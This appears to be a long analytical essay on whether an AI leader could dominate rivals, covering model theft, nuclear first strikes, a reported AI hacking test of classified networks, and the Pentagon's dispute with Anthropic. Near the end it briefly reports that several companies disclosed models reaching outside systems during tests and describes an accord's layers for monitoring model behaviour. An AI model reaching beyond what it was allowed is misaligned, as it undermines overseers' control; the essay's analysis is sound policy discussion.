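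Security measures can shorten a lead. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights from theft. At twice the usual pace, a six-week delay loses three months of ordinary progress. The delay is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that would wipe out the whole lead.

A rival that relies on stolen models has to keep stealing them, because each one goes out of date. Suppose it steals the leader's newest model every six months and does not improve it between thefts. Its lag would grow from zero on the day of each theft to six months just before the next, averaging three months. A rival that had also stolen the training methods could improve the model between thefts and fall behind more slowly.

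Court cases show that insiders take AI secrets, but reveal much less about what rivals gain from them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while involved with technology companies in China. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing on information from the chip companies where he had worked. Russia still makes no advanced chips, so the information was evidently not enough to let it do so. The October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer has so far produced only allegations.

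Court cases include only the thefts that somebody detects. If a foreign intelligence service stole secrets without being caught, there would be no trial, and its government would have every reason to credit its own engineers.

### The four years of the atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before the first American test, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

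A lack of plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb. The country, ruined by the war, had to find uranium, then build reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main constraint. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Congress ended most cooperation in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

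The next lead was shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. By then Soviet laboratories, reactors and designers were in place.

Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalent to the reactors. China already has enough of them to train strong models, so it resembles the Soviet Union of 1952 more than that of 1945, which suggests a lead over China of much less than four years. Russia is closer to the Soviet Union of 1945 because it has little hardware, though China might supply some.

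In one respect, a leader in AI would be better placed than the United States was with its nuclear monopoly. A Soviet copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, whereas a copy of a four-year-old AI model would be nearly useless against a rival with a new one. The United States also kept its lead in the number of warheads for decades after the monopoly ended. It had roughly 170 when the Soviet Union tested its first, and the Soviet stockpile did not catch up until the late 1970s. A leader in AI could similarly lose its secret but still be able to run more models than its rivals.

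### What to measure

The size of a lead is roughly the leader's pace of progress multiplied by the time rivals take to copy its work. If copying takes seven months and the leader moves at the ordinary pace, its lead is seven months of progress. If the leader's pace doubles, its lead grows to what would ordinarily be 14 months of progress. But if AI also helps rivals halve the copying time, the lead falls back to seven. Most of the disagreement about dominance is over whether the leader's pace or the rivals' copying speed will increase faster.

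The leader's pace is becoming easier to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. The share of research done by AI would help show whether AI is speeding that research up. So would METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people do. In tests METR published in July, six models had horizons between $0 and about $3,300 on the NanoGPT speedrun. A rise to millions of dollars would mean that AI could take over research at the scale on which companies do it.

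Copying time is harder to measure. It requires knowing when a company first had an ability or method, which may be months before the release, and when a Chinese company first had the same one. Outside auditors could record the first date under seal and publish it later. Governments would have to rely on intelligence or Chinese disclosure for the second.

A shared test would also help. Microsoft has already run its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private test data, with permission, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so their figures are comparable. Developers that split it differently would have to report loss per byte of text. An American and a Chinese company could both use a test set held by a neutral body, provided neither could train on it.

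Forecasts are a poor substitute for such measurements. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company's own warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, before the company released its August report.

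The case for a runaway lead would be much stronger if several companies kept speeding up through 2027 while copying still took seven months or more. If Chinese companies instead kept matching new American methods within about four months, as DeepSeek did with o1, a leader would need to move almost twice as fast to keep the lead it had when copying took seven months.

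## Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence would limit what a country could do with a lead in AI, even if rivals could not copy its technology. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs, discussed this limit with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little power over Moscow on issues that Russian leaders would risk nuclear war over. Losing the ability to retaliate would therefore hurt Russia most, though an attacker would have fewer weapons to destroy in China, which has a smaller arsenal.

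James Fearon's essay in the Kreps and colleagues collection compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

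To defeat nuclear deterrence, a state would need to destroy or disable practically all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", or stop nearly every weapon that survived.

### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 95%.

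| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Missile defence would greatly improve an attacker's odds, because a system that could not stop 300 warheads might stop the three or so that survived a first strike. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of the 300 on the ground, and its interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each survivor, there would be a 74% chance that none got through.

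The calculation unrealistically assumes that each warhead would survive or be destroyed independently of the others. If the country kept its 300 warheads on three submarines, with 100 on each, and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the chance of destroying all the warheads would be 97%. But if one submarine escaped, 100 warheads would survive.

A shared command network is a more serious weakness. Suppose every launch order has to pass through one network, and the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling it until the strike is over. The chance of any retaliation falls from 95% to about 48%, even though the attacker's missiles are no better. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends that armed forces using AI adopt a safeguard from nuclear command and avoid a single shared vulnerability.

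Attackers too have weaknesses that could make the whole strike fail at once. If a software error or decoy has a 10% chance of defeating the whole plan, the attack cannot be more than 90% likely to succeed, however accurate each missile is. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate such a risk reliably, because the strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy.

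Strategists disagree about whether a first strike has to be perfect. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute in which most academics think it makes little difference whether 10% or all of Russia's weapons get through, while the US government has long tried to limit the damage an enemy could do. Losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20, and a president who believed war was coming anyway might accept odds that he or she would reject in peacetime. AI could therefore weaken deterrence in a crisis without making a perfect strike possible.

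### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for them mostly by sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining many faint signals, such as sonar readings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface.

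Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost rather than physics has prevented a successful first strike. Pimpale imagines a leader in AI launching large numbers of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes. Other satellites would use laser pulses to detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, since satellites would detect it only some of the time. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

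Each of these methods has limits. Wakes are visible only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Winter-Levy says that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, which gives an attacker less water to search but makes it easier for their navies to destroy the attacker's drones. Navies can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets.

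Russia has some historical reason to worry about its submarines. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. It never became vulnerable enough for a splendid first strike, but the episode shows that one side can hold an advantage for years. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Fearon notes a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the three powers could move submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

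### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China's military parades in Beijing also provide pictures of its launchers for training the software.

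Suppose a satellite sees a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the warhead took only ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 140 square kilometres, which the attacker could cover with far fewer nuclear explosions. But the defender could make either area four times as large by building launchers that drive twice as fast, which does not require AGI.

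Soldiers can also protect mobile launchers with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, parking under bridges and building trucks that look like launchers. Edward Geist of RAND thinks that AI will make such deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine" and contrasts it with Hendrycks and colleagues' fear that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

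Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike may be computationally impossible, even with quantum computers. Fearon largely agrees, but Winter-Levy is less sure. Problems that no computer can solve exactly often have good approximate solutions, so Geist's argument is better evidence that a state could not be certain of success than that a risky strike would fail.

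RAND researchers still treat the question as open. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), including Geist and Mueller, list hiding versus finding among four basic military competitions that AI could reshape. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) had already warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles.

### Hitting everything at once

An attacker that found every weapon would still have to destroy them all within minutes, because the first explosion would alert the crews of the rest. Silos do not move, but destroying one takes an almost direct hit, and silo missiles can launch faster than any others. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. AI could plan the timing of the attack, but it could not make existing missiles fly much faster.

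Pimpale suggests firing missiles from submarines on a low path. These could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would threaten bases near the sea. But China has built one of its new silo fields near Hami, about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest coast, so a submarine would have to come dangerously close to shore to hit it that quickly.

Greater accuracy might also weaken leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on improvements in missile accuracy, and argues that small warheads could now destroy silos with little fallout. Pimpale puts the possible death toll at tens of thousands rather than millions. But that figure assumes the strike works, and one surviving missile aimed at a city could kill far more people than the whole attack.

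### Silencing the commanders

An attacker could also try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might make mobile or airborne command posts easier to find. It would help less against bunkers 700 metres underground, because an attacker who finds one may still be unable to destroy it, even with a nuclear explosion directly above.

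Hacking is the more plausible danger. Winter-Levy thinks it could delay the enemy's response, giving the attacker more time to carry out the rest of an attack. But the attacker would probably need to hide inside the network for a long time beforehand, and being discovered could start a crisis. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without seeming to begin a war. Fearon expects states to protect themselves by disconnecting more of these systems from outside networks and by using printed tables of random codes.

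Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia's Cold War-era Perimeter system was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if signals indicated that the leadership was dead. Cutting off Moscow from its forces could therefore trigger the launch that the attacker was trying to prevent. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

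In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't stop either country from using AI to look for the other's submarines or break into its networks.

### What the Mythos test showed

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's model Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the government's classified systems. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as the source of the claim. If the claim was literally true and applied to nuclear command systems, every nuclear state would have reason to be alarmed.

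Later accounts were more modest. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that Mythos found certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains that intelligence agencies were testing their own networks and that nobody had broken in from outside. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

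None of these accounts reports that the agencies tested nuclear command systems, or describes the access the testers started with. A tester who already has an account on a classified network has a much easier job than a spy in Moscow or Beijing who must first reach it. Blocking a launch order is also different from getting into a network to read documents. To support a first strike, an attacker would have to disable many separate systems at a chosen moment and keep them disabled until its missiles landed.

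The test still matters for nuclear command because it suggests that secrecy and isolation had not kept these networks free of flaws that a model could find quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. Nuclear command depends on software too, and much of it was written long before attackers could examine code this fast.

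A government that finds a flaw first can fix it, so the test may have left American networks safer. Russia and China cannot ask Anthropic to check theirs, so they would have to rely on their own models or on open-weight ones, which are some months behind. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani recommended that governments thoroughly review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.

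### Intercepting what is left

The surviving missiles would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, accompanied by decoys designed to look like warheads on radar. AI could predict their paths and might learn to pick out the real warheads. But it would need reliable data on how enemy decoys behave, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or corrupt it by running misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy also mentions discussion of an American defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

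Pimpale thinks AI could make such a defence affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. The United States could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea it considered in the 1980s and abandoned because of the cost.

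Pimpale's own figures make a hundredfold cost reduction look unlikely, and even a tenfold one would be difficult. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, and a $10 million interceptor would still cost more than $3 million. Further savings would have to come from factories, materials and parts. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, which is plausible, but building and launching the interceptors would still cost money.

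Another limit is that most orbiting interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. If one in 50 were close enough to reach missiles rising from a particular region, a constellation of 30,000 would have 600 in range, enough to fire two at each of 300 missiles. The enemy could launch more missiles from that region or first shoot down the interceptors above it.

Decoys could also undo the savings. If a $1 million missile released 20 convincing decoys, the defender would need at least 21 of the $100,000 interceptors, costing $2.1 million. Cheap interceptors therefore help only if AI can also tell warheads from decoys.

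### How Russia and China could respond

The simplest response is to build more weapons, as China is doing. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, expanding the arsenal from 300 warheads to 600 would cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 5% to about 0.2%. Against an attacker with a 99.99% chance, the same expansion would cut it only from 97% to 94%. A country that feared an attacker that capable would do better to add different kinds of weapons, so that no single breakthrough could defeat all of them.

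Russia has already begun to do this. Fearon attributes some of its newer weapons partly to worry about American missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and strike a coast, and missile interceptors would be useless against it. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia says flew 14,000 kilometres in an October 2025 test. That range could let it approach from a direction that defences do not cover. Neither weapon needs AGI. Both may perform less well than Russia claims. In 2021, China tested a weapon that travelled partly around the Earth before gliding towards its target.

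Fearon adds that a desperate state could hide small nuclear bombs in its enemy's cities. Even governments with large police forces fail to keep out illegal drugs. Pimpale replies that a leader in AI could counter each new weapon more cheaply than its rival could build it, but that is hard to believe of a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

Most of these responses carry dangers of their own:

| Response | What it makes harder | New danger |
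|---|---|---|
| More warheads and silos | Destroying everything | A costly arms race |
| Faster launchers and more decoys | Finding the real weapons | Road accidents involving nuclear missiles |
| Launching on warning, before enemy warheads land | Destroying missiles in their silos | Less time to recognise a false alarm |
| Letting local commanders or machines order a launch | Disabling command | A mistaken or unauthorised launch |
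| Torpedoes, cruise missiles and hidden bombs | Interception | Attacks that are harder to detect or trace |

Launching on warning worries people most because it leaves so little time to decide. If enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and detecting and confirming them takes 10, a leader has at most 20 minutes to decide and send the order. If the missiles arrived in 10 minutes, the leader would have no time, and a government might be tempted to let a machine decide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automatic threat is easier to believe because no frightened leader can back down, but this also means nobody can stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

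### Why fear could be dangerous by itself

Fearon thinks it unlikely that AGI would lead a government to plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to attack if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Mueller's point about perception implies that Fearon's reassuring argument would not prevent a war if Russian leaders didn't believe it.

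Before language models became famous, nuclear and AI experts at RAND workshops similarly concluded that if AI improved one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons, the other might build more of them or even consider striking first (Government Executive, 2018).

Rivals would see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond, but they might see nothing if the United States wrote better software for analysing images it already collected. Winter-Levy thinks such hidden progress could open a dangerous period in which AI improves faster than rivals adapt. Washington also could not easily prove that it had no such software, so a false rumour of a breakthrough could cause some of the same fear as a real one.

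*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been tempted to attack before Moscow could catch up. AGI might create a similar jump by compressing decades of weapons research, but a country would still have to build the weapons AGI designed.

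AI could make warning systems either safer or more dangerous. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could help the United States process and check signs of a missile launch. Better monitoring could reduce misunderstandings, a benefit RAND researchers also recognised in 2018, according to ScienceBlog. But Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's confident output over their own judgement. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* also warns that AI might predict a launch and prompt an attack on missiles before anyone had decided to fire them.

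### What evidence would settle it

The United States could test whether AI threatens submarine-based deterrence by trying to track its own submarines. If its best AI could follow every one of them for months while their crews tried to evade it, submarines would no longer be a safe deterrent. If it regularly lost even one for several hours, a first strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would remain a gamble. Success against American submarines would not guarantee success against Russian ones, which are different, but repeated failure would be strong evidence that deterrence still held.

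Interceptors would need to stop large groups of missiles, along with decoys the interceptors' designers had never seen, for less than the missiles cost. Testers without inside access would have to disable several independent nuclear command networks at the same moment and keep them down for at least half an hour. Mythos's reported results don't come close to that.

Even good results in all these tests would leave some doubt, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Governments would also keep most of the results secret, especially any showing that their own submarines were easy to follow. Outsiders could still watch for changes in where warheads are deployed. American submarines carry about half of the country's deployed warheads, so a sudden decision to move many of those warheads to bombers and land-based missiles would strongly suggest that the navy no longer believed its submarines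 could stay hidden.

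## Whether governments can keep authority over AI companies, revenue and armed force

Some writers expect AGI to weaken governments' control over their own companies, taxpayers and soldiers. A nuclear arsenal can keep foreign armies out, but it won't make these groups obey. The best available test of part of that prediction is the American government's public fight with one of the country's leading AI companies in 2026.

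### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. For some time the Pentagon accepted these restrictions. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

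That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

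Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying the notice, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

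Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not alter the model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, but said the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

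The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

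Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, though civilian agencies may use it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills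 Kramer, notes that the government only had to win once to put contractors who rely on Claude at risk.

The government showed that it could hurt a leading AI company, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the government did not get the contract it wanted. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic kept both restrictions. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA had begun using Anthropic's new model Mythos, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products.

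This supports Bremmer and Suleyman's claim that governments depend on AI companies for expertise, but it does not show that such companies are becoming sovereign. Anthropic resisted by asking the state's courts to protect it, which makes sense only if it expected their rulings to matter.

### Self-policing at the White House

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies had reason to make concessions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests.

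The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

Trump's "super intelligence" accord, signed by six AI chief executives, has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super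 intelligence' accord*.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Michael, who called Anthropic a security threat in March, is a member and now helps coordinate the government's dealings with the company. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista noted that the announcement gave the group no stated authority and no role in enforcing the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later the Force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

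The Force met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company's board committee will "aim" to review compliance by 31 January as well.

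So far the companies mostly police themselves. Each hires its own auditor, sets its own standards and reports to its own directors. Clayton has cited finance as a precedent, where regulators and the industry worked out risk models together. But a regulator can fine or close a bank that fails its audit, and the accord has no regulator with equivalent powers.

Washington, however, has chosen to rely on the companies. When the Commerce Department wanted two of Anthropic's models restricted in June, a letter was enough to get them taken offline within hours. If a company misses the January deadline and the Force stops it from releasing its next model, the accord will have become a form of state control. The companies will learn that they can ignore the accord if missing the deadline has no consequences.

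Companies can also gain influence by working inside the government, which may still look fully in charge even when it takes its suppliers' advice about what to buy. In September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend future military capabilities. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Watchdog groups sued, and a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

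### How the companies compare with states

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua. The table compares those rates with approximate government spending in 2025. The Chinese figure includes local governments, while the other two cover only central government.

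| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| United States, federal spending | 7,000 |
| China, general public spending | 4,000 |
| Russia, federal spending | 500 |
| Nvidia, revenue at its latest quarterly rate | 463 |
| OpenAI, revenue at its November rate | 50 |

The American government spends more in three days than OpenAI takes in each year. Nvidia takes in nearly as much as the Russian government spends, but it has no police force and has to pay its suppliers and staff out of that money.

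The companies look larger by valuation than by revenue. Basu reports that Anthropic has described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A valuation is what investors would pay now for all of a company's future profits, so it is not comparable to a government's annual budget. It also depends on the state, because the shares would be worth much less if investors expected the government to seize the data centres.

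An American president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill the government's orders before other customers'. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Donald Trump cancelled in January 2025. No court has decided whether a president could use the act to force a company to retrain a model or abandon a contract term. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so a president who tried to seize an AI company without that authority might also lose in court.

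Chinese companies have less protection from the state. The Communist Party has committees inside most large firms, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to help the intelligence services. State bodies hold 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance, where the stake comes with a board seat. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's record share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The following year they fined Alibaba, Ma's other company, about $2.8 billion. The state's authority over the companies was clear afterwards, but investors became wary of Chinese technology firms, and Beijing has since tried to win them back.

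The Russian state owns just over half of Sber. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to local buyers for about $5.4 billion, after the government required a discount of at least half. The state therefore has firm control over Russia's AI companies, but they are far behind the leaders, partly because many founders who disliked such control have left.

All three governments can still discipline companies at home. Russia has no such power over OpenAI, and neither does any other country that buys its AI from abroad. It would be evidence that a government had lost this power at home if a company kept operating after a final court order to stop, and the government gave way because banks, hospitals and the army could not work without the company's models.

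### A company that governed and then lost its territory

The English East India Company shows that a firm can acquire nearly all the powers of a state. It began in 1600 with a royal charter to trade. In 1765, after its army had defeated local rulers, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It used the money to hire more soldiers, most of them Indian, and by 1803 it had about 200,000.

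The British government took control of the East India Company slowly. The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, soon after a famine in Bengal, and Parliament attached conditions to the loan that rescued it the following year. In 1784 Parliament created a board through which ministers could direct the Company's political decisions, and later charters ended its trading monopolies. In 1857 many of the Company's own soldiers rebelled. Britain suppressed the revolt, and the Crown took over the Company's territory and army in 1858.

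This history suggests that a company's home state is likely to prevail over it in the end. The East India Company could not legally exist without its charter, which Parliament could refuse to renew. American AI companies depend on Washington in a similar way, and Washington can reach their data centres much more easily than London could reach Bengal.

But the Crown took over only 93 years after the East India Company gained taxing rights, and many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company during that time. The Mughal government never recovered its authority. A foreign company can therefore help destroy one state while remaining subject to another. This is a better warning for countries that import AI than for the United States or China.

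A government that seized an AI company would get its chips and model weights, but the researchers could resign. This limits the comparison with the East India Company, whose officials and soldiers the Crown could keep in their jobs when it took over India.

### Taxes still come mostly from work

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" begins when a government no longer needs its workers' taxes. The US government still depends heavily on them. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of federal revenue, and payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, supplied another third. Some income tax falls on investments, so taxes on wages probably provided around two-thirds of the total. Corporate income tax provided about 9%.

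Replacing workers with AI would reduce this revenue unless Congress changed the tax rules. Suppose an employee costs 100 and the government collects 30 of that in income and payroll taxes. The employer replaces the employee with an AI service that costs 20, half of which is profit for the AI company. The employer's profit rises by 80 and the AI company's by 10, and at the federal corporate rate of 21% the government collects about 19 of the combined 90. A rate of about 33% would restore the lost revenue. If competition forced the employer to cut its prices, much of the gain would go to customers, and the government would need to tax spending instead.

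China already depends less on direct taxes on workers. Its personal income tax supplied about 8% of tax revenue in 2024, while value-added tax, which consumers ultimately pay, supplied more than a third. But people who lost their wages would buy less, so much of the revenue from value-added tax still depends on work. Oil and gas provided about 30% of Russia's federal revenue in 2024, which makes Russia the closest of the three to the kind of state Drago and Laine describe.

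### What oil wealth did to democracy

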